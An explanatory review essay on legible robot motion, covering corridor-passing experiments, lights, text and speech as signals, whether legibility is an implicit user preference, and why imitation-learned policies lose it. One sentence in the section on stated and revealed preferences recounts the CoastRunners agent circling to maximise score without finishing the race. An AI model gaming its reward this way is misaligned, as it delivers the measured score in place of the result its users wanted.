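Two people walking toward each other usually work out how to pass without speaking, through gaze, posture and small changes of path. Sometimes they both step the same way and then both step back, which Hart, Mirsky and colleagues call the "hallway dance" in *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019). In the university building where Hart and colleagues run a fleet of service robots, the most common conflict is that a person and a robot stop face to face when they should pass each other.

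*Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) traces such failures to how robots model people. A robot that treats people as moving obstacles fails to anticipate them and surprises them with its own movement, so they react unpredictably. A robot that allows for uncertainty about people, but not for their willingness to make room, may freeze because no path looks safe. One practical remedy is for the robot to count on people's cooperation, but people can only cooperate if they can tell what the robot is about to do.

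### A straight path reveals only the destination

Much of the earlier work on legible navigation focused on revealing the robot's destination, as did the research on robot arms. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) argue that this doesn't suit a corridor, where the legible path to a destination is the same as the predictable one.

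Legible and predictable paths differ when an efficient path to the robot's true goal would also fit another goal. This never happens in a corridor with a goal at each end, because moving toward one end means moving away from the other.

We can check this with the path-length model. If the robot starts at the near end and travels a distance $s$, it can be at most $s$ closer to the far end and at most $s$ away from the near end. Only a straight line along the corridor reaches both limits, and it is also the most efficient path. After one metre on this line, the observer gives the far end a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$, the highest possible for a path of that length.

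The candidate goals are now two points at the far end, one on each side of the centre line. A robot that drives straight down the middle stays equally far from both, so the probability of each side remains 0.5 the whole way. The robot has to move over early to show which side it will take.

A passing side also differs from a cup in that it can change during the approach. If the person drifts towards the side the robot has chosen, a robot that keeps to that side may cause the conflict it was trying to avoid.

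### Five controllers in one corridor

Goyal and colleagues tested these ideas in a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, built from room dividers. Their 45 participants, mostly in their early twenties, played factory inspectors who walked back and forth to put stickers on an easel at each end. A wheeled robot always came the other way, at no more than 0.33 metres per second. Each participant made six trips with each of five controllers and filled in a questionnaire after each set of six.

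All five used *model predictive control*, in which a robot plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Twenty times a second, the robot compared 250 possible movements over the next three seconds, assuming that the person would keep walking at the same velocity. It scored each movement by

$$J = a_F J_F + a_L J_L,$$

where $J_F$ covers safety, efficiency and obstacles, $J_L$ rewards movement that reveals the robot's intention, and $a_F$ and $a_L$ are weights. The controllers differed in $J_L$:

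- **No legibility** set $J_L$ to zero, so the robot only avoided collisions and made progress.
- **Destination legibility** rewarded movement that showed which end of the corridor the robot was heading for.
- **Fixed-side legibility** used the two points beside the centre line as candidate goals. The software picked one at random and the robot kept to it for the whole encounter.
- **Adaptive-side legibility** used the same two points, but the robot inferred from the person's movement which side they were likely to take and signalled the other.
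- **Social Momentum**, an existing method, treats the person and the robot as two bodies moving around each other. The sign of their combined angular momentum shows on which side they will pass, and its size shows how settled that is. The robot favours movements that strengthen whichever side is emerging.

The table gives the average results. Participants rated competence and discomfort on nine-point scales.

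| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 18% |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 9% |

Participants rated Social Momentum and the adaptive controller significantly more competent than the other three. They also found the adaptive controller significantly less discomforting than the fixed-side and destination controllers. The differences were modest, with about one point separating the best and worst competence ratings.

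The researchers used people's average acceleration to measure how smoothly they walked, since it rises when people repeatedly speed up, slow down or swerve. Acceleration was highest with destination legibility. It was significantly lower with all three passing-side controllers than with either destination legibility ($p < .01$) or no legibility ($p < .05$ or better).

Making the robot's destination legible did no better than leaving legibility out. The reward for revealing the destination favours a straight line down the corridor, which is often where the person is walking. Participants complained that this robot ignored where they were and took the path they were already on.

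Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between controllers, which does not fit the other results. This was the questionnaire's most direct measure of legibility. The question's wording may partly explain the result. Everyone knew that the robot was going to the other end of the corridor, so someone who answered literally would have given every controller a similar score.

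### When is a conflict resolved?

After this null result, Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of legibility in how people and the robot had moved. At each moment, they calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current velocities. If $\Delta p$ is the robot's position relative to the person and $\Delta v$ its relative velocity, the closest approach will come after a time $\tau$, at a distance $D$:

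$$\tau = \max\left(0,\ -\frac{\Delta p\cdot\Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2}\right), \qquad D = \lVert \Delta p+\tau\,\Delta v\rVert.$$

For two walkers moving parallel to the walls, $D$ is the sideways gap between them. The researchers counted a conflict as resolved once $D$ rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there. The conflict-resolution time in the table is the time from that moment to the closest approach.

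Undistracted participants walked at about 1.1 metres per second, so the gap between them and the robot closed at roughly 1.4 metres per second. With Social Momentum, the person and robot had typically settled the encounter while still more than two metres apart. With no legibility, they typically settled it at about 40 centimetres, and with destination legibility, when they were almost level with each other.

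Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer time as a sign that people worked out earlier which side the robot would take. The measure alone can't establish this, because a sideways gap counts no matter who creates it. A robot that moves over early resolves the conflict even if the person hasn't noticed. The last column of the table gives some idea of the robot's contribution by comparing how much each party's changes of velocity reduced the predicted conflict. People did most of the avoiding even with Social Momentum, but the robot did more of it with the controllers that resolved conflicts early.

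### Clear signals, good manners and giving way

A robot that moves to one side early signals where it will pass, gets out of the person's way, and may also follow the local custom of keeping to one side. Any of these might make people walk more smoothly, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their study only partly separates the three.

The fixed-side controller chose its side at random, which helps to separate the effect of signalling from the effect of custom. Across the study, 69% of encounters ended with the person and robot passing on the customary side. The share was 81% with destination legibility and 76% with no legibility, since those robots left the choice to the person. With the fixed-side controller it was 51%, about what random choice should produce. People still walked more smoothly with this robot than with either of those two and resolved conflicts about a second earlier,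 so the benefit can't come only from choosing the customary side.

Committing early to either side may be useful in itself. In *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022) designed a controller whose level of attention to a person rises as they approach. Above a critical level, the controller is mathematically guaranteed to strongly favour one side, even with no reason to choose either, which breaks the deadlock.

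Participants rated the robot that chose a side at random exactly as competent as the one without legible motion, and some said it didn't adapt to how they walked. Ratings rose only when the robot also adapted to the person's choice of side. Committing early to a side may be enough to make walking smoother, but people seem to think better of the robot only if it also accommodates them somewhat.

Choosing a side at random does not separate signalling from giving way, because a robot that moves off the centre line leaves more room whichever side it takes. The fixed-side robot did significantly more of the avoiding than the robot with no legibility.

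Hart and colleagues came closer to testing a signal separately from giving way. In their test corridor, the robot signalled a lane change when the person was 4 metres away but didn't start to turn until 2.75 metres, which was too late for most people to react to the turn itself. It always moved to its left, against the North American habit of keeping right, so anyone who missed the signal and kept right would block its path. Some participants saw a virtual head on a screen turn towards the robot's lane, and others saw a blinking light strip. Eight of the 16 who saw the head avoided a conflict, but none of the 11 who saw the light did. An understandable signal can therefore help before the robot has made any room, although this signal was a head turn rather than a path.

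In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, the custom of keeping right had a large effect on how people judged a robot. Ikeda, Higger and colleagues had 166 people rank four videos of a four-legged robot meeting someone in a corridor. In one video, the robot kept right, walked slowly and pointed its arm where it was going. Each of the other videos left out one of these behaviours. People ranked the complete version best and the one where the robot didn't keep right worst. They also felt less safe with that robot than with one that kept right but walked more than twice as fast.

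Leaving out any one behaviour also lowered the ratings for the other two. The robot that didn't keep right seemed harder to understand, although it still pointed, and the one that didn't point seemed less respectful of custom, although it still kept right. Viewers evidently don't judge these qualities separately. Roboticists don't always separate them either. Ikeda and colleagues treat keeping right as a custom but note that earlier researchers used it as a legibility signal. Their study included only four of the eight possible combinations of behaviours, so it can't show how much each one contributes alone.

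### Pedestrians who are paying attention to something else

Most models of legible motion assume that the observer is watching. Goyal and colleagues represent a less attentive observer with a parameter $\lambda$:

$$P(G\mid\xi)=\frac{\exp\left(-C(\xi,G)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{G'}\exp\left(-C(\xi,G')/\lambda\right)},$$

where $C(\xi,G)$ is the cost of reaching $G$ given the movement so far. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the differences between the goals. Suppose the robot's movement fits passing on the right better than passing on the left, by one unit of cost. An observer with $\lambda=1$ gives the right side a probability of 0.73, while a distracted one with $\lambda=4$ gives it only 0.56. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the observer's belief becomes completely flat, with 0.5 on each side. As it approaches zero, the observer becomes certain of the side that fits better.

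To bring the distracted observer up to 0.73, the robot would have to make the difference in cost four times as large. The model implies that a robot should exaggerate its motion more around people who aren't paying attention. But this is a crude model of distraction, because it weakens all evidence equally. Someone reading a message may miss the first two seconds of the robot's approach, then look up and see the rest clearly.

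Taylor (2024), in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, had 32 people watch a robot move between six goals, with and without a distracting task. On some routes, the robot first had to cross an area where it was hard to show its goal. On those routes, people were confident of the goal for longer when the robot signalled later in the path, whether or not they were distracted. Dragan and Srinivasa's score gives more weight to early signals, which makes sense only if the robot has room to give one and somebody is looking.

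In their second study, Goyal and colleagues had 45 new participants do the sticker task while listening to a recorded passage through earphones and answering questions about it on a phone. They reported about twice as much mental demand as participants in the first study and walked about 14% more slowly. The robot used Social Momentum, the adaptive-side controller or no legibility, and did not adjust $\lambda$ to the distraction.

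People walked more smoothly beside the legible robots, although only the difference between Social Momentum and no legibility was significant ($p < .05$). Conflicts ended 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive controller and 0.81 seconds with no legibility. All three differences were significant.

These times are longer than in the first study for every controller, including the one with no legibility, whose time rose from 0.28 to 0.81 seconds. Distracted people are unlikely to have been better at reading a robot that gave no deliberate signal, and slower walking explains only a small part of the rise. The two studies used different people, so the comparison is rough, but it is another reason not to treat conflict-resolution time as a pure measure of how soon people understand the robot.

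The researchers had predicted that legibility would help more when people were distracted, but found no evidence that it did. Participants' ratings of the three controllers did not differ significantly. Their answers were more uniform than in the first study, as if most had noticed only that the robot was safe enough. This gap between behaviour and ratings raises a separate question about preference. The robot was slow, which probably let people pay more attention to the recording than they would have near a faster one.

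### Motion compared with lights, text and speech

A robot could also announce what it is about to do. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, using videos of a four-legged robot turning, setting off, passing someone or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. Each of 210 people watched ten clips, predicted the robot's next action from six options, and rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 7.

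| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body motion | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

Body motion tripled the share of correct predictions but lowered people's confidence from about 4.7 with no signal to 4.2. Confidence was above 5.5 with text or speech. Trust did not differ significantly between signals. Adding a second signal to text, speech or lights did not make predictions more accurate.

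The comparison favours text and speech, because they stated the action in phrases such as "turning left" and the list of answers included "Turn Left". The videos also showed the robot's display enlarged. The body motions were leaning, crouching or moving an arm, and Cohen and colleagues had not optimised any of them for legibility. The robot followed the same path whichever signal it gave, so the study doesn't test the kind of early sideways movement that helped people in the corridor.

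Video studies may also overstate how well people understand explicit signals. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, showed the same messages to 97 people online and 139 visitors at a museum in Munich. A wheeled robot conveyed each message either with lights or through a small humanoid mounted on top, which could speak, point and turn its head. On average, people interpreted 65% of the messages correctly online but only 35% in the museum, and the drop was largest for lights. For an upcoming turn, 77% of answers were correct with the humanoid and 33% with lights. Lights did much better for an error, at 77%, probably because people already associate red with faults. The study didn't test motion alone, so it is unclear whether people's understanding of motion would drop as much outside a video.

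The message the robot needs to convey also matters. In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018), 12 people crossed a wheeled robot's path at right angles. On some trials the robot was supposed to let the person go first, and on others it was supposed to go first itself. The robot only avoided collisions, planned its motion using a model of how people would respond, or planned with that model and could also send a signal to a vibrating device the person wore.

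| Robot's intention | Avoidance only | Planned motion | Planned motion and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the person go first: person passed in front | 33% | 72% | 94% |
| Go first itself: person passed in front | 55% | 50% | 11% |

The robot's motion conveyed "after you" fairly well, because the robot slowed down early. It did not convey "I'm going first", because a robot that is going first just keeps moving, which looks much the same as a robot that hasn't detected anyone. The yielding signal also worked less well for timid participants, who tended to hang back, so the robot sometimes had no need to slow down and they never saw the signal.

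Motion is better than other signals for showing which side to take or that the robot is giving way, because the same movement also makes room. It needs no extra hardware or shared language, and it can work when someone is wearing earphones, as Goyal and colleagues' distracted participants were. Other signals are better when the robot intends to keep going, has no space to move aside, or needs to convey something unrelated to movement, such as a fault.

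People may have to learn explicit signals before they can understand them. Che and colleagues taught every participant the two vibration patterns before the experiment. In an earlier corridor test, described in *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018), people couldn't understand a robot's turn lights. Hart and colleagues report that people understood the lights after watching the robot make one turn with its light blinking. A passer-by who meets the robot for the first time won't have seen that demonstration.

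## Whether legibility is a preference, and in what sense it is implicit

A user who never mentions a robot's movement may still want to be able to read it. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People near a robot have to anticipate what it will do.
2. Legible motion helps them.
3. When they have tried legible motion and the alternatives, they tend to choose it.
4. They do not ask for it beforehand, and neither the instruction nor the measure of success contains it.
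5. So a robot that only completes its task can fail its user.

### How well the premises hold

People need to know a robot's goal for some kinds of work but not others. Someone making tea can't choose ingredients without knowing which cup the robot is reaching for, but someone screwing nuts onto bolts doesn't need to know which block the arm will pick up. Dragan and colleagues suggest that functional motion may be enough for repetitive factory work, or for tasks where everyone's role is fixed in advance. They recommend predictable motion where people work close to a robot but don't have to coordinate with it.

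The second premise also holds only in some situations. Legible motion helped volunteers when two cups stood close together but made no difference when they stood far apart. The motion also has to reveal something the person needs to know. In the corridor study, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, people found the robot that signalled its destination more frustrating, and more mentally and physically demanding, than the two that adapted to the person's choice of side.

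The most direct evidence for the third premise is the tea experiment, where 12 of 18 volunteers preferred the legible program. If they had chosen at random among the three programs, about six would have picked it, and the chance of 12 or more doing so would be well below 1%. Its lead over the predictable program, 12 to 5, is less certain on this question alone, but it was significant once the researchers added the answers about speed and ease. The volunteers thought they were comparing "programs", so they are unlikely to have chosen the legible one to please the researchers. The ratings in the shared-control study also favour legible motion.

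The fourth premise contains two claims. The one about instructions and success measures is easy to confirm, since "fetch the cup" doesn't specify a path, and a robot that fetches the cup succeeds however it moves. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that success labels carry too little information for training, and that asking which of two attempts is better merges several notions of quality into one ambiguous answer.

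The claim that people don't ask for legible motion has less direct support. Participants in the tea experiment and the corridor and shared-control studies were not asked beforehand how they wanted the robot to move. After watching the robot in *Through the Clutter*, many people asked for smoother or straighter movement rather than exaggerated movement.

Indirect evidence comes from a study of gambling choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent given only a person's choices predicted what they would choose in 13 new pairs with 74% accuracy, compared with 71% for an agent given only their instructions. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

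When an AI system wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices, so words could convey these preferences, but people had trouble finding the right ones. People's own instructions did only three percentage points worse than their choices, and about a quarter of people did better with instructions. However, the participants could look back at their 13 choices as they wrote, while someone giving a robot its first instruction usually has no such comparisons.

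The conclusion follows if "can" means "in some situations". The functional arm is the best example. It fetched the cups, so it would not have lost points on a measure of success, yet volunteers rated it below the other two on every scale. This shows that people want motion they can follow. The evidence that they prefer an exaggerated reach to a direct one is weaker, and the disadvantage of a direct reach is often small. In the tea experiment, a direct reach meant a longer wait before starting but didn't delay the tea.

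### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

Whether legibility counts as a preference depends on what "preference" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that disciplines analyse the notion differently. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws useful distinctions between several things an AI system could aim to satisfy.

A robot could follow a person's instructions, but following them literally can easily go wrong. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise the game score kept going in circles and never finished the race. A robot could instead follow what the person meant, or their *revealed preferences*, the ones their behaviour shows. But many different preferences could explain the same behaviour, and behaviour only provides evidence about choices that people actually face. A robot could also follow *informed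 preferences*, which are what a person would want if they were rational and had the relevant information. To find these, someone has to correct the preferences they observe, and people may disagree about the correction.

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want. The tea volunteers' answers to "Which program do you prefer?" were stated preferences. The volunteers had already tried all three programs, so their answers were better informed than a request made in advance would have been.

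They were not fully informed, however, because they never experienced the extra time a detour can take. In Liu and colleagues' physical shared-control test, people did experience that delay and still rated the legible robot much higher. Liu and colleagues write that users prefer the slower, clearer help, but they did not ask participants to choose between the two kinds of help.

Coordination time and walking smoothness measure behaviour, but they don't reveal a preference between robots, because the researchers decided which robot each person got. A test of revealed preference would let volunteers choose the program for another round, ideally with a trade-off, such as accepting a slightly slower robot to get the legible one. The closest evidence in these experiments is that people steered less when the arm's help was legible, but this shows a willingness to leave more of the work to the robot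 rather than a choice between robots.

So the experiments mostly measured preferences that people stated after some experience, which leaves open whether they had them beforehand. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people both reveal and construct their preferences through interaction. The tea volunteers partly fit this, since they came to see the wide reach as the natural one only after working with it.

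Methods for training robots often assume that people already know their preferences. In Tian and colleagues' formal model, for example, the person knows the reward that encodes their preferences, and the robot has to discover it. This assumption suits the bag of chips, because its owner knew from the start that they wanted the chips whole. A tea volunteer probably already wanted to know the robot's goal, but had no opinion about how far its arm should swing. Their wish to know the goal was implicit because nobody mentioned it, but their preference for a particular reach may not have existed until they saw it.

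### Objections

One objection is that people want legible motion only because it helps them learn the robot's goal, and they stop wanting it once they know the goal. The evidence largely supports this. People who didn't have to guess the goal mostly chose the direct reach as the one they expected.

Many ordinary preferences are instrumental, but they are still preferences, as when someone wants an umbrella only because it is raining. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of what matters to people but shouldn't be the final target. For a robot, this means that exaggerated motion is worth having only while someone learns something from it. If a simpler signal conveys the same information, the robot loses nothing by moving directly.

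People can still care how a robot moves when they know its goal. One volunteer in the tea task said she felt less confident with the functional arm even on orders where she already knew which cup it would reach for, and the researchers saw some others hesitate on those orders. These people lacked predictable motion rather than legible motion.

People can prefer one kind of motion to another without being able to say how the two differ, just as they can prefer one chair to another without knowing which measurement makes it comfortable. This weakens the objection that people can hardly prefer legible or predictable motion when they can't tell the two apart by introspection. The tea volunteers' ratings of the two qualities rose and fell together, but most volunteers said the goal of the predictable reach was somewhat less clear, and some correctly said the wide movement had helped. They were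 unreliable about which reach they would have expected, but that is a separate question.

The objection is stronger against attempts to learn the preference by asking people. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports a preliminary study of 12 people, which found signs that people comparing videos of robot trajectories overlook less noticeable features and form biased criteria. The swing of an arm is easy to miss when viewers don't need to infer the robot's goal from it. People also may not know how best to express their preferences. When Ellis and Huang let participants decide whether an agent should use their choices or their instructions, the participants picked the more accurate option no more often than chance.

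Ratings can also differ from behaviour. In the corridor, people distracted by a phone task walked more smoothly beside a legible robot but did not rate it higher. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their attention without consciously working out what the robot intends. If so, they benefit from legible motion without having an opinion about it, and it is more accurate to say that such motion is in their interest than that they prefer it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* treats a person's interests as a separate target from their preferences. Designers who care about interests as well as preferences need to measure both.

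Finally, the preference varies from person to person. A third of the tea volunteers did not choose the legible program, and extroverts were less likely to choose it. In *Towards engagement models that consider individual factors in HRI* (2015), a study of 56 people assembling an object with a robot, more extroverted people talked more, but extroversion was unrelated to how often or how long they looked at the robot's face or hands. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that extroverts choose the legible program less often because they watch the robot less and miss its signals.

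### Preferences differ between tasks as well as people

Researchers have long expected preferences about robot motion to vary. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) tested a learning method on household and grocery-checkout tasks and allowed for preferences to differ between users, tasks and surroundings. In *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2025) add that one person's preferences about how a robot moves around them can change over time and may depend on the context.

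Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*. People showed a robot arm how to do a household task, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher. The robot then reproduced the task in different ways and used their feedback to learn which way they preferred. Each option balanced several objectives so that improving on one would mean doing worse on another. The first study tested a limited set of options with 10 people, and the second let 20 people explore a wider range across several tasks.

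When people moved on to a new task, such as closing the dishwasher, the robot tried to reuse the preference it had already learned, but preferences differed between tasks as well as between people. In particular, how much smoothness people wanted varied significantly with the task. People did share some preferences, including a general wish for smooth and efficient movement.

People also did not demonstrate the movement they preferred. According to the paper's news release, they wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves. This suggests that users' demonstrations, like their instructions, can leave out what they want, which supports the fourth premise in a way that the lottery study can't. Part of the gap may reflect how hard it is to give a robot arm a smooth demonstration.

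The clearest results are about smoothness rather than legibility, and they come from short tasks. Still, if people generally like efficient motion, they would have reason to dislike exaggeration whenever they gain nothing from it. One amount of exaggeration probably won't suit every task, or every person doing the same task.

### Writing the preference as a trade-off

These conditions can go into a single score for how good a trajectory $\xi$ is for a person:

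$$U[\xi] = B[\xi] + w\,L[\xi] - k\,X[\xi].$$

Here $B$ is the value of getting the task done, $L$ is the legibility score, and $X$ is how much longer the path is than the direct one. The weight $k$ is how much the person minds each extra unit of movement, and $w$ is how much legibility is worth to them. A simple choice for $w$ is

$$w = w_0\,a\,n,$$

where $a$ is the ambiguity of the scene and $n$ is how much the person's next action depends on knowing the robot's goal, both between 0 and 1. The constant $w_0$ is what legibility is worth to this person when both are at their highest. Multiplying $a$ and $n$ makes $w$ zero if the goal is already obvious or if the person doesn't need to know it.

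The legibility score already reflects some of the ambiguity, but it usually keeps rising after a person would have understood the robot's goal, so $w$ has to fall as well.

Liu et al. and Goyal et al. also add a weighted legibility term to the value or cost of doing the task, but the researchers chose these weights themselves. For example, Goyal et al. set the reward for revealing the robot's intention to 100 and the penalty on the cost of the path to 0.1 for three of the corridor controllers. They tuned each controller to make progress and avoid collisions while producing the intended behaviour. In the formula above, $w$ is instead a claim about a person that could be wrong.

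The earlier example with two objects shows the trade-off. The direct path was 4.12 units long and had a legibility score of 0.59, while the wide path was 4.47 units long and scored 0.70. The other numbers here are invented. Completing the task earns 10 points, $w_0$ is 10, and each extra unit of movement subtracts 2 points. The movement penalty is therefore 0.7 points larger for the wide path, regardless of who is watching.

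| Situation (invented values) | $a$ | $n$ | $w$ | Direct path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea-maker who must infer the cup | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 14.8 | **15.0** |
| Person at the same table doing separate work | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | **11.1** | 10.6 |
| Nobody present | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | **10.0** | 9.3 |

The wide path scores higher only if $w$ is above about 6.4, where its extra 0.11 of legibility is worth 0.7 points. The margin is narrow even for the tea-maker, and a volunteer who minded detours twice as much would do better with the direct path. Two people with the same need to coordinate could therefore reasonably choose different robots. A success measure would record only $B$, which is 10 in every row.

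### Hard cases

When a robot works alone at night, nobody needs to infer its goal, so $w$ is zero and functional motion is enough. The user's preferences may be exactly the same as during the day, but nobody is there to benefit from legible motion. If a cleaner might walk in, the robot needs some way to notice and change how it moves.

If a robot announces "I'm taking the blue cup" and a person hears and understands it, the goal is no longer ambiguous and the direct reach is best. The announcement helps less when there are two blue cups. In a video study by Cohen and colleagues, speech conveyed a robot's next action far better than body motion did. They point out that speech and text are limited in practice by background noise, the range of languages people speak, and displays that not everyone can see.

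Pagliarani and colleagues propose that the robot rely mainly on its motion, and explicitly give way or ask for clarification when motion can't resolve the ambiguity. That seems sensible when the goal is the middle object in a row of three, because swinging to either side doesn't make the goal clearer.

A user in a hurry gains more from knowing the goal early but also minds a detour more. If hurrying doubles both $w$ and $k$, the better path stays the same, because only their ratio matters. The better path does depend on whether the person or the robot is slower. If the person is slower, an early signal saves time. In the tea experiment the robot was slower, so a longer reach would have delayed the tea.

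In a corridor, the robot's detour doesn't inconvenience the person and may clear their way. Goyal and colleagues compared how abruptly people changed speed beside the robot without legible motion and beside the Social Momentum robot. Among distracted people, speed changes were gentler beside the Social Momentum robot, by 0.12 metres per second squared for slower walkers and 0.25 for faster ones. This result is tentative because the overall test for an effect of walking speed was not significant, and people who walk fast aren't necessarily in a hurry.

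The most difficult case involves two people. A user who tells the robot to fetch a cup knows which one they mean, but a colleague working at the same counter doesn't. The user would be content with a direct reach, while the colleague needs a legible one. The user may also want some legibility if they aren't sure the robot understood. One could add up $w\,L$ for everyone present, which with the invented numbers would favour the wide path. But then the user waits through the detour for the colleague's benefit, so the robot is no longer satisfying a *user* preference.

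*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that there must be limits on what users can have AI systems do to other people. It discusses setting them by John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may use AI as they like so long as they don't harm others. If the colleague could misread the arm and put a hand in its way, the user's wish for a quick reach doesn't justify the risk. If the colleague would only lose a second waiting to see which cup the arm takes, the principle doesn't settle the matter, and whoever runs the tea shop has to decide whether the quicker reach justifies the wait.

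## How learned policies lose legibility and predictability

Imitation learning trains a policy to match the demonstrators' actions. In the simplest version, which Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, call a regression policy, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this average error as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(o)-a\rVert^2.$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, such as its camera images, $a$ is the action the demonstrator took, and $\pi_\theta(o)$ is the action the policy outputs. The formula has no term for an observer or candidate goals, so a policy that copies a reach perfectly gets zero error whether the reach is clear or confusing.

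A *diffusion policy* produces a short sequence of actions by starting from a random sequence and removing noise from it step by step. During training, the developers add noise to demonstrated actions and the network learns to estimate what they added. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsive Noise-Relaying Diffusion Policy*, write the error as

$$\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(A^{(k)}; O, k)-\varepsilon^{k}\rVert^2,$$

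where $A^{(k)}$ is the demonstrated sequence with noise at level $k$, $O$ is the observation and $\varepsilon^k$ is the noise. This formula doesn't mention an observer either.

Regression and diffusion policies differ when demonstrators did the same task in distinct ways, called *modes*. A regression policy tends to blend the modes, because the average of the demonstrated actions has the lowest squared error. A diffusion policy can learn the whole distribution of actions and pick a different mode on each attempt.

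### Demonstrators with nobody to signal to

People who record demonstrations already know the goal and mostly want to get the task done. Unless someone asks them to, they have little reason to swing the arm wide to show where it is going. Large robot datasets therefore probably contain few legible reaches, but this is an inference from how people record them, not a measurement.

The best direct evidence comes from *Legibility Diffuser*, by Bronars, Cheng and Xu, and concerns the order in which a robot handles objects. The paper used recordings of a robot in a simulated kitchen with seven objects. In each recording, the robot moved four of them, always in the same order. In the test, the robot's true goal and a rival goal shared all but one object, so an observer could tell them apart only once the robot handled an object that belonged to just one goal. The robot scored higher the earlier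 it handled the object unique to the true goal, and zero if it handled the rival's unique object first.

When the telling object came first in the demonstrators' order, a plain diffusion policy scored 0.67 for legibility. The demonstrations averaged 0.60, and going straight to that object would have scored 0.83. When it came sixth, just after the rival's object, the policy scored 0.22, the demonstrations averaged 0.26, and going straight there would have scored 0.73. The policy was therefore about as legible as the demonstrations, which followed the demonstrators' habits rather than an order chosen with an observer in mind.

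Even a method designed to seek out legible behaviour scored only 0.26 in the harder case, because the recordings contained almost no legible behaviour to copy. Some of the low scores may also come from robots that never reached the object that would reveal their goal, since the test goals had five objects and the recordings had only four.

### A faithful copy of mixed demonstrations

Suppose that demonstrators do sometimes move legibly. In the earlier scene with two objects, the direct path had a legibility score of 0.59 and the wide path 0.70. Imagine that 80% of the demonstrations take the direct path, 20% take the wide one, and all of them reach the right object. A policy that copies this mixture faithfully also succeeds every time, and its average legibility is

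$$0.8\times 0.59+0.2\times 0.70\approx 0.61.$$

Suppose a learned policy reaches directly for an object four times out of five and swings wide the rest of the time. A person working beside the robot can't know which reach is coming. Averaging the reaches gives a path that the person never sees, and a test of task success doesn't distinguish this policy from one that always swings wide.

The effect on predictability depends on what the observer expects. The older score, $\exp(-C)$, assumes the observer always expects efficient motion. Scaled so that the direct path scores 1, it gives the wide path 0.71 and the mixture an average of 0.94.

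To someone who has worked with the robot for a few weeks, the mixed policy is less predictable than either style alone, because they expect the robot to do what it usually does. If it always took the direct path, or always the wide one, they would be right every time. With the mixture, their best guess is wrong on one reach in five. If they have learned the proportions, the log-probability that Pagliarani and colleagues use to measure predictability averages about −0.50 for the mixture, compared with 0 for either style alone.

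Whether real policies behave like this depends on the policy and the data. When Bronars and colleagues trained policies on 200 human demonstrations of reaching for one of two blocks, the plain diffusion policy reproduced the whole spread of paths, while another method, implicit behavioural cloning, settled on one arbitrary mode. Settling on one mode should make the robot easier to get used to, but its legibility depends on which mode that is.

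Pan and colleagues found much less variety on common benchmarks. They studied flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies and also turn random noise into actions. They looked at situations where several actions should be equally good. In one, a robot about to push a T-shaped block could pass it on either side, but every path the policy planned went to the same side. In two other tasks, the planned actions also formed a single cluster.

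A policy that can learn several modes doesn't necessarily learn them. Mixing modes is a risk mainly when the demonstrations for one goal clearly differ, as they did in the block-reaching data. A policy that always passes on the same side may be predictable, but that side wasn't chosen to help observers.

### The measured gap

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, from October 2025, gives the clearest measurement of how much legibility a plain policy loses. In simulation, a robot had to reach one of two blocks. For one block, a plain diffusion policy succeeded every time but scored 1.54 for legibility, while the most legible demonstration scored 2.02. For the other block, the scores were 1.23 and 1.69. A three-dimensional version with a simulated arm gave similar results for one block and a smaller gap for the other.

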